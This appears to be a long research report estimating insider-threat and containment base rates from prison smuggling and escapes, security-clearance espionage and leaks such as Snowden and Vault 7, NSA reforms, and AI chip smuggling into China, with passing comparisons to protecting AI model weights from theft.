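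The 0.9% figure counts arrests rather than convictions, so it may include innocent people. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Smuggling cases at Georgia prison fizzle* (2025) describes 23 cases at Calhoun State Prison, involving 33 arrests, that the district attorney dropped because nobody had sent the drugs to the state laboratory. But the figure also leaves out smugglers who were never caught, which is probably the larger error, so it is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of Georgia employees who smuggled.

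Even a small chance of each employee being caught makes at least one case likely in a large prison. If each of a prison's 200 staff had an independent 0.9% chance of being caught in a year, the chance of at least one case would be 1 − 0.991<sup>200</sup>, or 84%. Real cases cluster in certain prisons, with at least 19 at Calhoun alone, so some prisons will have fewer cases than this suggests and others many more.

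Georgia is probably worse than most states, given the medians in the 20-state survey, so its rate should not be applied to prison staff in general. Georgia has not obviously improved since, although the state has raised pay and officer turnover fell from 40% in fiscal 2023 to 28% in fiscal 2025. Georgia Department of Corrections investigators arrested 51 employees for offences of all kinds in fiscal 2023, or 0.8% of staff, and 71 in fiscal 2025, or 1.0% of the 6,916 full-time staff listed in the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*. The increase could be due to chance or to more thorough investigation.

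### How often prisons search their own staff

Prisons search staff less than they search prisoners, even though staff enter and leave every day. In the 20 state systems that Shukla and colleagues analysed, 95% used random pat searches on prisoners and 65% used them on security staff. The gap was narrower for surveillance cameras, which covered both groups in 95% of systems, and for walk-through metal detectors, which covered both in 90%. Almost all the systems searched employees' bags.

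These percentages show only whether a system ever used a method. For frequency, the best figures come from the Justice Department's inspector general, who examined 109 federal prisons from January to September 2014. All staff had to pass a metal detector and put their belongings through an X-ray machine every day. On top of that, each warden could order periods of random pat searches. The 109 prisons held 434 such periods in about 89,271 shifts:

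434 ÷ 89,271 = 0.49% of shifts

High-security prisons held the fewest search periods, averaging 3.4 each over the nine months, compared with 4.7 at low-security prisons. A typical period lasted 38 minutes and each search takes about two minutes, so one officer searching without a break could have checked about 19 people. Half of the 16 high-security prisons held periods of only 15 minutes. Staff caught with a forbidden item at the front desk could usually take it back to their cars.

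The inspector general first recommended searching staff in 2003, but by 2016 the Federal Bureau of Prisons had still not established regular searches. The bureau said in 2006 that it expected to search 5% of the staff on each shift at least once a month, but after talks with the union it never adopted that figure. In 2013 it issued a policy with no minimum frequency. The union successfully argued that the bureau had not fully negotiated the policy, and the bureau withdrew it in June 2015. The bureau reinstated the policy in March 2016 with three minor changes but still no minimum. Two of its senior officials acknowledged that the bureau needed a more effective policy, and one agreed that a single search period every three months was ineffective.

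### Do single measures work?

Prison systems have bought a lot of equipment without finding out whether it reduces contraband. *Bureau of Prisons* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that federal prisons had tested several phone-detection technologies without a plan for measuring their effectiveness. A decade later, 70% of the systems in the 20-state survey said they wanted help assessing the measures they already used.

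The evidence on random searches of staff is mostly opinion. Federal managers told the inspector general that they believed the searches deterred smuggling, but that they had never recovered anything solely because of one. Searches took place in one shift out of 200, so finding nothing is weak evidence about how well frequent searches would work. The bureau also had no consolidated record of what it had taken from staff before the 2013 policy, so nobody could compare recoveries before and after the policy.

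Body scanners are hard to judge from what they find, because a scanner that deterred every smuggler would find nothing. Two senior federal officials attributed a rise in recoveries between 2012 and 2014 to new detection technology and regular cell searches. In the sentencing data, surveillance of all kinds uncovered about 28% of drug contraband, and scanners accounted for about 5% of that, or 1.4% of the total. An evaluation would need to compare drug-test results, or some other measure of prevalence, at prisons with and without the scanners.

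Mail screening has the same problem. In 2019, Texas flagged about 3,500 letters a month, or 0.5% of prisoners' mail, as suspicious or impossible to inspect, but a letter could be flagged just for having stickers or perfume on it. Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska and Utah have tried similar restrictions, and The Texas Tribune found little evidence on whether they work.

The most detailed test was of a managed access system, which detects phones inside a prison and lets only approved ones connect. California ran one for 11 days in 2011. The system detected 2,593 different devices and blocked more than 25,000 calls, texts and internet connections, or about ten per device. This shows that it could block a lot of traffic, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the attempts that got through. The California Council on Science and Technology, an advisory body, doubted the result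 because the test was small and didn't deal with interference from the prison buildings and the surrounding area. Still, managed access has an advantage over gate searches and mail rules because it works the same way whether a phone arrived with an officer or by drone.

### Does the contraband just take another route?

If smugglers switch routes when one closes, closing it will reduce contraband by less than that route's former share. Measuring this shift would require counts for each route before and after the closure. Texas published only totals, so people who say that staff replaced visitors there are inferring it from the fact that the totals didn't fall and from what staff and prisoners told reporters. Officials, who gave no numbers, said that smugglers using the mail adapted by disguising their letters as correspondence from lawyers, which prisons have less freedom to inspect.

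The two American surveys appear to show displacement on a larger scale, but the later one asked only about phones and covered different states. In 2018, prisons called visitors a big problem more often than any other route. In 2020, when at least Texas and Georgia had suspended visits, most of the 20 state systems put visitors among the least serious sources. About 35% named items thrown over the fence as a serious problem, and 25% named staff. Visitors were a minor route for phones in the federal cases too, so the change in the question could explain the whole difference.

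A prison may also have several routes open at once, in which case smugglers hardly need to adapt when one closes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Georgia investigators tapping phones to catch drone pilots overheard evidence of a separate scheme, in which at least six officers were apparently helping a prisoner at Valdosta State Prison move drugs and money.

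## Why do so few prisoners escape from the same prisons?

Prison staff in England and Wales found 15,375 phones in the year to March 2026, but no prisoner escaped from inside a prison. HMPPS recorded 14 escapes that year, all while staff were escorting prisoners outside. Prisons can fail to keep phones out and still hold their prisoners because a prisoner is harder to move than a phone, and staff notice sooner when a prisoner is in the wrong place. Prisons are worse at preventing their own paperwork errors, which led them to release 192 people by mistake in the same year.

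### How often Category A prisoners escape

Prison Reform Trust's *Understanding and improving the Category A review process* (2026) quotes the official definition of a Category A prisoner, which covers anyone whose escape would be highly dangerous and "for whom the aim must be to make escape impossible". Eight high-security prisons, including Belmarsh, Manchester and Long Lartin, hold male Category A prisoners. HMPPS counts two Category A escapes in the 29 years to March 2026, one in the year to March 2012 and one in the following year. The count includes escapes from escorts as well as from prisons, so either escape may have happened on a journey.

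A rate also needs the number of Category A prisoners, which the government doesn't regularly publish. Ministers gave Parliament totals of 820 in January 1998, 889 in February 2000 and 965 in November 2001, according to the official record in Hansard (1998), Hansard (2000) and Hansard (2001). In 2017 a Category A prisoner put the figure at around 1,000 in UK Parliament's *Written evidence from a serving prisoner, HMP Wakefield*, with about 830 of them in five long-term prisons. The most recent clue is a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners* (2026), which says that officials carried out 909 Category A reviews in 2025. Most of these prisoners have one review a year, although new ones wait two years for theirs. An average of 900 seems reasonable for the whole period:

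900 prisoners × 29 years = 26,100 prisoner-years

2 ÷ 26,100 = 0.000077, or about 1 escape per 13,000 prisoner-years

An average of 800 or 1,000 would change the result only to 1 in 11,600 or 1 in 14,500. The small number of escapes matters far more. The usual margin of error would be 2 ± 1.96 × √2, or −0.8 to 4.8 escapes, and a negative number of escapes is impossible. An exact interval based on the Poisson distribution avoids this. If μ is the expected number of escapes, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is:

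P(k) = e<sup>−μ</sup> × μ<sup>k</sup> ÷ k!

The upper limit is 7.22, the μ at which two or fewer escapes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.242, the μ at which two or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 26,100 prisoner-years gives a 95% interval from about 1 escape per 108,000 prisoner-years to 1 per 3,600.

Belmarsh had about 80 phone finds per 1,000 prisoners in a year, compared with 0.077 Category A escapes per 1,000, so the phone rate was roughly a thousand times the escape rate. Even using the top of that range for escapes, it was almost 300 times as high. The comparison is rough because only about an eighth of Belmarsh's men were in Category A, but the true gap is probably wider, since staff miss some phones and very few escapes.

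These figures come from one prison system, so they show that a prison can hold its prisoners even when phones are smuggled in, but not that every prison does. They also don't show that Category A conditions keep the escape rate low, because the rate for all prisoners in England and Wales lies inside the Category A interval, at 14 escapes among about 87,300 people, or 1 in 6,200.

### Most prisoners may never try

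The rate of 1 in 13,000 is per prisoner-year, not per attempt, and many Category A prisoners may never attempt to escape. Officials assign the category by how dangerous a prisoner would be if he escaped, and seldom consider how likely he is to escape. The prisoner who wrote to Parliament had multiple sclerosis and complained that men in wheelchairs were in Category A too.

A separate scale covers the risk of escape. Prison Reform Trust explains that "standard" means there is no specific information pointing to an escape, "high" means a man has, for example, money or associates who could help him escape, and "exceptional" means there is also credible intelligence of a plan. In January 1998, six of the 820 Category A prisoners were exceptional risks. At its last inspection, Frankland, a high-security prison in County Durham, held 258 Category A men and 13 high-risk men, or about 5%.

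Suppose that men with a serious prospect of escaping accounted for 5% of all Category A prisoner-years, and that both escapees were among them. That would be two escapes in about 1,300 prisoner-years, or one per 650. This is a pessimistic guess, because nobody has published the two men's risk levels alongside the totals, but the rate would still be low for people with the means to get out.

Absconds from open prisons suggest that lack of interest can't fully explain why so few people escape from closed ones. HMPPS records an abscond, not an escape, when a prisoner leaves without overcoming a physical barrier or the direct supervision of staff. In the year to March 2026 there were 112 absconds for every 1,000 people in open prisons whose main offence was theft, and 41 for every 1,000 whose main offence was robbery. If prisoners whom governors trust to stay leave at these rates, many people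 in closed prisons would presumably leave too if they could.

### Why a person is easier to contain than a phone

A drone can deliver a parcel to one of Manchester's broken windows, described earlier, and so avoid the gate, the searches and the locked doors. A prisoner leaving by the same window has to fit through the hole and then cross the grounds and the perimeter wall without anyone seeing him. A corrupt officer can hide a phone in a jacket and carry it through the gate, but can't hide a prisoner that way.

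Several barriers in a row make an escape much less likely. If a prisoner has to pass four, and each independently stops 90% of attempts, his chance is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000. The calculation fails if he can avoid several barriers at once. In 1987 two Category A prisoners escaped from Gartree in Leicestershire by helicopter, so the height of the wall made no difference. Nethercott explains in a Cambridge thesis on high-risk Category A prisoners that the Prison Service responded by creating the three escape-risk levels, with extra restrictions for the upper two.

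One of those restrictions is close record-keeping. Each high-risk prisoner has a small yellow book with a number, and staff refer to him by that number whenever they move him around the prison. They make an entry every hour, so they should notice within an hour if he goes missing. Other prisoners don't have hourly entries, but staff still count them several times a day. The Prison Service's *PSI 09/2015* (2015), one of its instructions on Category A, covers accounting for prisoners alongside cell allocation, searching and external movement.

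Officers can detect a missing prisoner by counting because they know how many prisoners there should be. If a wing should hold 60 men and an officer counts 59, the officer knows something is wrong without searching anywhere. Officers also know there should be no phones, but they can check this only by looking in every mattress, pipe and body cavity, and finding one phone doesn't reveal whether there are others. Counts can still go wrong, for instance if one prisoner pretends to be another, so staff need to check names too. A count would also miss copied model weights, because the original file would still be there.

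An early alarm is useful because the police can bring a person back. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), the police quickly recapture most people who escape. Of the 14 who escaped in the latest year, ten were back in custody within 30 days. An incident officially counts as an escape only if the prisoner is free for at least 15 minutes or commits an offence before being recaptured. So in the year with no recorded escapes from prison, someone may still have got over a wall and been caught ten minutes later.

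Failure also has worse consequences for an escaping prisoner than for a smuggler. Someone who escapes and is recaptured usually faces prosecution and may go to a stricter prison, whereas a smuggler who loses a parcel can send another. This discourages escape attempts, so fewer succeed even if the prison is equally good at stopping both. Suppose a prison stops 99% of each, and faces 1,000 attempts to smuggle in a phone and ten escape attempts a year. On average, ten phones get in every year, and one prisoner gets out every ten years.

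### Escapes happen on journeys

Outside the walls, a prisoner may have only a van, a pair of handcuffs and two or three members of staff to get past. Contractors made 589,420 prisoner journeys in the year to March 2026, mostly for the courts, and 11 prisoners escaped from them:

589,420 ÷ 11 ≈ 54,000 journeys per escape

The 95% Poisson interval runs from 1 in 107,000 to 1 in 30,000. Another three prisoners escaped from HMPPS's own staff during escorts. Escapes from inside prisons have not exceeded four in any year since 2004–05, out of a population of tens of thousands.

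Journeys take up very little of a prisoner's time, yet they accounted for 11 of the year's 14 escapes. About 87,300 prisoners spent a combined 31.9 million days in custody that year, and journeys would have made up less than 2% of those days even if every contractor journey had lasted a whole day. The low escape rate per journey can also add up at a busy prison. Belmarsh's prisoners made more than 800 trips to and from court in one month, or about 9,600 a year at that pace. If its escorts were only as good as the national average, Belmarsh could expect an escape every five or six years.

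Prisoners who go out without an escort disappear more often, though still rarely. Prisons let selected prisoners out on temporary licence 404,005 times in the year, often to work or see their families, and 51 failed to come back by midnight on the day they were due:

404,005 ÷ 51 ≈ 7,900 releases per failure to return

Prisoners released on licence abscond at about seven times the rate at which prisoners escape from contractor escorts. Prisons can choose lower-risk prisoners for release, while escorts have to take whoever is due in court, so escorts probably reduce escapes by much more than a factor of seven.

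### Releases in error

Prisons release far more people by mistake than they lose to escapes. HMPPS recorded 192 releases in error in the year to March 2026, almost 14 for every escape. The causes include lost warrants, miscalculated sentences and recall notices that nobody acted on. If a prisoner tricked staff into the release, for example by impersonating someone else, it counts as an escape.

The controls that stop escapes do little to stop these releases. Gate staff let the person out because they are following the paperwork. The prison then takes the person off its list, so the next count, which compares the people in the building with that list, can't detect the error. Someone has to notice that the sentence or the warrant was wrong, and even the released person may not know.

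The official figures show how long this can take. By its cut-off in early June, HMPPS had recorded 258 releases in error for the year to March 2025. It later added 54 more, bringing the total to 312. This means 17% of the cases (54 ÷ 312) were still missing from the count at the cut-off, although between about ten weeks and 14 months had passed since the releases.

The latest figure of 192 is therefore likely to rise too. If late reports add the same proportion as last time, the final total will be:

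192 × (312 ÷ 258) ≈ 232

HMPPS is right to compare 192 with the earlier count of 258, which gives a fall of 26%. Comparing it with 312 would inflate the fall to 38%, because the older cases have had an extra year to come to light. A low recent count of accidental failures may just mean that people haven't found them all yet. Prison escapes rarely stay hidden for long, since the next headcount should reveal them.

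A rough rate is possible, although the Ministry of Justice warns that the right denominator isn't available. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2025) gives 14,946 releases from sentences for April to June 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026) gives 14,038 for the next quarter in its January issue, and the April and July issues add 14,643 and 12,977:

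14,946 + 14,038 + 14,643 + 12,977 = 56,604 releases

192 ÷ 56,604 = 0.34%, or about 1 in 295

With the projected total of 232, the rate would be 1 in 244. Both rates are somewhat too high, because the count of mistaken releases includes people awaiting trial or sentence and the count of releases doesn't. The official count of mistakes leaves out people whom prisons freed by correctly following an order that a court had written up wrongly. Lynne Owens's independent review of releases in error found limited understanding of how much risk these releases present, and the Ministry of Justice is still working on better figures.

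## How often do people with security clearances leak or spy?

Known spying by Americans with security clearances is very rare, at roughly one new case a year for every three million people cleared. Suspected leaks to the press are more common, with government agencies reporting roughly 10 to 20 a year for every million people cleared. Neither figure includes undetected cases, and there could be many. The CIA learned of the largest data loss in its history only when WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the files.

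### Counting the known spies

A security clearance is the government's permission to see secrets up to a certain level, granted after a background investigation. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) contains the most thorough public count of Americans who spied. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been spying for 20 years.

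Herbig's study covers 209 people and draws on press reports, books and other public sources. Most were convicted, but she includes people who defected, died or made a deal before trial if there was clear evidence against them. She also counts would-be spies whom the authorities stopped in time. She groups everyone by when they began.

| Began spying | People | Held a clearance at the time | Cleared spies per year | Stopped before passing anything | Lasted five years or more |
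|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 1.5 | 6 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 5.0 | 29 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 1.4 | 19 | 12 |

Across the three periods, 62 people had no clearance when they began, and Herbig could not establish the status of another nine. A third of the 62 relied on an accomplice with access to secrets. The base rate below leaves out everyone without a known clearance because its denominator is the number of people with clearances.

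That number is surprisingly hard to find for most of the period. FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives 4,917,751 people in October 2012 and describes this as only the third official tally ever prepared. By October 2019 the total was 4,243,937, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The calculation here assumes an average of 4 million from 1990 to 2015:

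4 million people × 26 years = 104 million cleared-person-years

37 ÷ 104 million = 0.36 known spies per million cleared-person-years

An average of 3 million clearance holders would give a rate of 0.47 per million, and 5 million would give 0.28. Herbig also treats leaking as a type of espionage. Her chapter on leaks describes eight people, only one of whom is on her list of offenders without clearances. Subtracting the other seven from the 37 leaves 30 spies in the ordinary sense, or 0.29 per million.

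This rate is far lower than the one for prison staff in Georgia, where arrests and dismissals over contraband came to about 9,000 per million employees a year. New cases among cleared people appeared three and a half times as often in the 1980s as after 1990. Herbig attributes much of the 1980s increase to young enlisted servicemen who tried to sell secrets and usually failed.

The average also conceals a large difference between levels of clearance. In 2019 only 33% of cleared people were cleared for Top Secret, but 26 of the 37 recent spies had held that level or above. If the 2019 split applied throughout:

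Top Secret: 26 ÷ (104 million × 0.326) = 0.77 per million

Secret or Confidential: 11 ÷ (104 million × 0.674) = 0.16 per million

People with Top Secret clearances became known spies about five times as often as people with lower clearances. Foreign intelligence services have more reason to recruit them, but agencies may also watch them more closely and catch more of the spies among them. All these rates would be about 44% higher if they counted only people with current access, because 30% of those cleared in 2019 did not have it.

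Better pay would probably do less to prevent these cases than to prevent smuggling by prison staff. Money was a motive for only 28% of the people who began spying after 1990, and 68% received no payment. Divided loyalty was the next most common motive, at 22%.

### The spies who are missing from the count

Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, reported to Cuban intelligence for 17 years before her arrest in 2001. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn worked for Cuba for 30 years. Investigators might never have found Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer who had recruited Montes, if Montes had not named her after pleading guilty. Long spying careers are fairly common. Of the 155 people in Herbig's study who passed information to somebody, 56 (36%) did so for five years or more.

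Slow discovery makes recent years look better than they were. Long careers fell from 37% of cases in the earliest group to 18% in the latest, which Herbig calls heartening. Some of that fall must come from the cut-off date, because anyone who began in 2012 and went on for ten years would still have been undiscovered in 2015. A rough correction is possible. In the earliest group there were 25 long careers to 43 short or failed ones. Applying the same ratio to the latest group, which had 55 short or failed ones, gives:

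55 × (25 ÷ 43) ≈ 32 long careers, instead of the 12 known

The extra 20 people would bring the group from 67 to 87. If cleared people are missing from the count in the same proportion, the rate would rise from 0.36 to 0.46 per million. PERSEREC's earlier reports show the same lag. The total grew from 173 in 2008 to 209 in 2015, and some of the people added had started spying decades earlier.

This correction covers only spies who are eventually caught. No data exist on those who never are, so we can only make assumptions about their number and see how much they might matter. The true rate is 0.92 per million if half of all spies are never caught, and 4.6 per million if nine in ten never are. For an organisation with 1,000 cleared employees, the highest rate implies a 0.46% chance of a new spy each year, compared with 0.036% at the known rate. A company targeted by foreign intelligence services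 should expect a higher rate than average, since most cleared people work on nothing those services would pay a great deal for.

But some of these spies used methods that would not work for stealing a large file. Kendall Myers memorised information at work or took notes, and only occasionally carried documents home. Ten of the 62 offenders without clearances relied on their memory of secrets from earlier jobs.

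### Leaks to the press

When an agency sees its secrets in the news, it can send the Justice Department a referral, a report of a suspected crime. FAS obtained the yearly totals for 2009 to 2015, which ranged from 18 to 55. FAS's *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) adds the next year, and FAS (2019) gives an average of 39 for the whole of 2009 to 2016, followed by a jump to 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018. Agencies sent 71 in 2019. The table compares the referrals for three of these years with official counts of people with clearances:

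| Year | Referrals | People cleared in October | Referrals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 46 | 4,917,751 | 9.4 |
| 2018 | 88 | 4,074,815 | 21.6 |
| 2019 | 71 | 4,243,937 | 16.7 |

Like contraband finds, referrals depend partly on how hard officials look. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021) shows this for 2017, when the CIA alone sent 75 referrals. In the previous ten years, the CIA had sent 93% of its referrals in the same year that it opened a file on the leak. In 2017 the figure was 41%, so about 44 of the 75 concerned older files:

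75 × 0.59 ≈ 44

120 − 44 = 76 referrals

Even without those, 2017 had almost twice the earlier average. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's leak investigations at the time, told The Intercept that White House pressure had produced more referrals and a higher share of weak ones. Some of the leaks may have come from outside the agency that reported them. CIA officials blamed many on the House Intelligence Committee, which received CIA intelligence for its oversight work.

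Referral counts don't measure how much information leaked. The Snowden leak, which involved about 1.5 million documents, led the National Security Agency (NSA) to file two referrals on the day of the first story. As FAS points out, the years with the biggest leaks therefore don't stand out clearly in the totals.

Few leak referrals lead to a suspect. Aftergood (2010), in *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years*, reports that agencies sent 183 referrals between 2005 and 2009. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, about one for every 13 referrals. The Justice Department told Congress that most referrals lacked the information needed to begin an investigation, usually a complete list of the people with authorised access. An organisation that knows exactly who can open a file has a much better chance of finding out who leaked it.

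Sella Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who trusts each employee at 99.99%. If that figure covers a year, it implies 100 leaks per million people. The referral rates are between a tenth and a fifth of that, but they count only leaks that an agency noticed and chose to report. If agencies report between a tenth and a fifth of leaks, 99.99% would be about right for the average cleared person.

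The public evidence from 2025 onwards consists of individual cases, so it can't be used to update an estimate of how often people with clearances leak or spy. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025) records that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, referred two people to the Justice Department in April 2025 and said a third referral was imminent. The Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* announces five charges of passing on secrets and one of keeping them against a man who allegedly printed classified documents and took them away. Printing is a practical way to take a report of a few pages, but not two terabytes of model weights.

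Careless disclosure is the hardest of the three to measure. Referrals concern suspected crimes, so an employee who loses a document or says too much over dinner usually won't appear in them. Convictions don't separate carelessness from spying. Herbig notes that prosecutors sometimes let a spy plead guilty to mishandling documents, often to avoid discussing secrets in open court.

### Four large losses

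Most leaks in the yearly totals involve one or two news stories. The four cases below are closer to the theft of a model. In the first three, one person took a large collection, either at once or over some months. In the last, the person kept taking documents even as colleagues noticed.

| Case | The person's access | How much left | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Hundreds of thousands of documents | WikiLeaks began publishing, and an online acquaintance informed the authorities |
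| Edward Snowden, 2012–13 | Systems administrator for an NSA contractor | About 1.5 million documents | Newspapers published stories |
| Vault 7, 2016 | CIA employee with access to the network where the agency built hacking tools | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | WikiLeaks announced it about a year later |
| Jack Teixeira, 2023 | Air National Guard IT worker with a Top Secret clearance | Photographs of hundreds of documents | Posts spread from a private chat server |

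In every case, publication exposed the loss. A thief who quietly sells files to a foreign government leaves no such clue, so the known cases probably overrepresent people who wanted an audience.

Manning's workstation could write to CDs, so copying files and carrying them out required no special skill. According to The Intercept, the State Department made a criminal referral on 22 February 2010, four days after WikiLeaks published the first of the department's cables. WikiLeaks still published many more. Agencies then expanded their employee monitoring programmes, but people could still carry files out of the NSA on removable media.

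The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes how Snowden used his access. He worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. In July 2012 he began copying web pages in bulk with two programs that the NSA kept on its networks for legitimate work. He later used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials.

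Snowden's copying set off no alarm because it looked like part of his job. Another administrator asked why his files took up so much space, but accepted an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA had also missed a warning when it first approved him in 2009. It checked a shared clearance database before a new entry appeared in his record, and the database didn't alert it to the change. The CIA refused him access the following year because of that entry.

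The committee concluded that three fairly simple controls would have greatly reduced the loss or stopped it: automatically detecting misuse of the copying programs, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need them, and requiring two people for any transfer to such media. The committee did not interview Snowden, and The Intercept (2016) reports that he and other critics vehemently reject its conclusions. Much of that dispute is about his character and motives, which matter less here than how the files got out.

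Three years later the CIA had similar gaps. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users of its tool-building network shared administrator passwords, that the CIA had no effective controls on removable media, and that old data stayed available indefinitely. The network also lacked software to monitor users, although the agency's main office system had it. Yet the network had passed its security accreditation and met every agency requirement. The task force admitted that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards that breaches at other agencies had shown to be necessary.

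Because of poor logging, estimates of the loss range from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. That is the difference between less than a tenth of a two-terabyte model and 17 full copies of it. According to the CIA report, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder on that network, which held the final versions of the CIA's tools. It reasoned that the folder was better protected, that its several terabytes would have been harder to export, and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones would have been easier to exploit. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a kind of secret with no known bulk loss. It supports RAND's view that size helps the defender, but only weakly, because the folder was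 also better protected and the CIA was partly inferring what WikiLeaks had from what WikiLeaks published.

Many of the task force's recommendations are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't easily check whether the CIA carried them out. In August 2016, after the theft but before anyone at the agency knew of it, its inspector general reported that the CIA had still not introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires something like a physical token as well as a password.

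The Air Force inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four separate instances of questionable activity, but that full knowledge of them stayed within the squadron, The Daily Beast reported. Nobody outside the unit therefore had the whole picture before the leaked documents spread to Twitter and elsewhere. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* traces the documents to a closed server on the chat service Discord.

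The Air Force responded mainly with punishments. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports action against people ranked from sergeant to colonel, including the removal of the wing's commander. The Air Force also took the intelligence group off its mission, and other units were still doing that work eight months later. These steps don't show whether airmen elsewhere have become more willing to report a colleague.

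Four such losses between 2010 and 2023 come to one every three and a half years for the whole US government. With an average of 4.4 million people cleared:

4 ÷ (14 years × 4.4 million) = 0.065 per million cleared-person-years

This rate is a minimum, since the four are not a complete list. In 2016, the House committee mentioned other recent breaches at the NSA. The rate is also a poor guide to the risk from any one administrator, because most cleared people could never have accessed 1.5 million documents. A rate for administrators alone would be far more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many there are, and the NSA didn't know.

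### What the NSA changed after Snowden

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The Defense Department's inspector general then checked seven of the measures, those concerning administrators and others with special access, and reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which the department has since declassified.

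| Measure | Finding in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of access levels for administrators | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second login step for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
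| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done |

Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three, including the NSA's large data centre in Utah. The agency also did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside. Requiring two people to open the door gives limited protection if either of them can then reach the equipment unobserved.

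This rule covered access to rooms, but Snowden had copied files over the network from his desk, so even perfect control of the doors would not have stopped him. The House committee had put more emphasis on requiring two people for transfers to removable media, and separately told the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators.

The NSA's attempts to reduce access show how an agency can report progress without making any. Before the leak, it tracked privileged users in a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had by the time of the audit. It withdrew privileges from some users, made them reapply, and treated the new total as a reduction from an earlier figure that it couldn't document. The total then kept rising. The agency's list of staff who could move data on removable media had also become corrupted shortly before the leak, so it compared the number of new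 applications with an unsupported estimate and declared the measure complete. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news summary of the audit, says the NSA cut the number of its administrators, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence of an overall reduction in privileged users.

The NSA accepted the recommendations but defended its record. It said that it had acted urgently after the leak, that it had made good progress in a short time, and that no measure could remove insider risk completely. The auditors agreed with the last point but criticized the agency for starting without a plan to measure whether each change worked, and for marking some changes as complete when they were only partly done.

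The problem with data centres continued after the audit. A Daily Beast report from July 2018, reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, describes a review by the NSA's inspector general. The review found that, five years after Snowden's leaks, the agency had still not carried out its plans to require more than one person for access to data centres and equipment rooms, and was not always scanning removable media for viruses.

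## How much do export controls on AI chips leak?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or a third of China's. The true amount could be less than half or more than twice this estimate, because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered. Export officials have a harder job than prison officers, since Nvidia and its partners sell these chips openly around the world and only some customers are barred from buying them.

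### What the controls forbid

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and exporters now also need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips will be. The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the exporter knows will give such companies remote access to a significant amount of computing power. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments to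 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user or country.

What counts as a leak, rather than a legal sale, has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it relented. It has since licensed exports of the stronger H200. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally use foreign data centres to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

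### How researchers estimate the smuggled total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first widely used estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total to produce a range.

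CNAS researchers simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud computing firms abroad, buy large batches directly from server builders or chipmakers, and re-export some of the chips. Most of the simulation's inputs came from news reports. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

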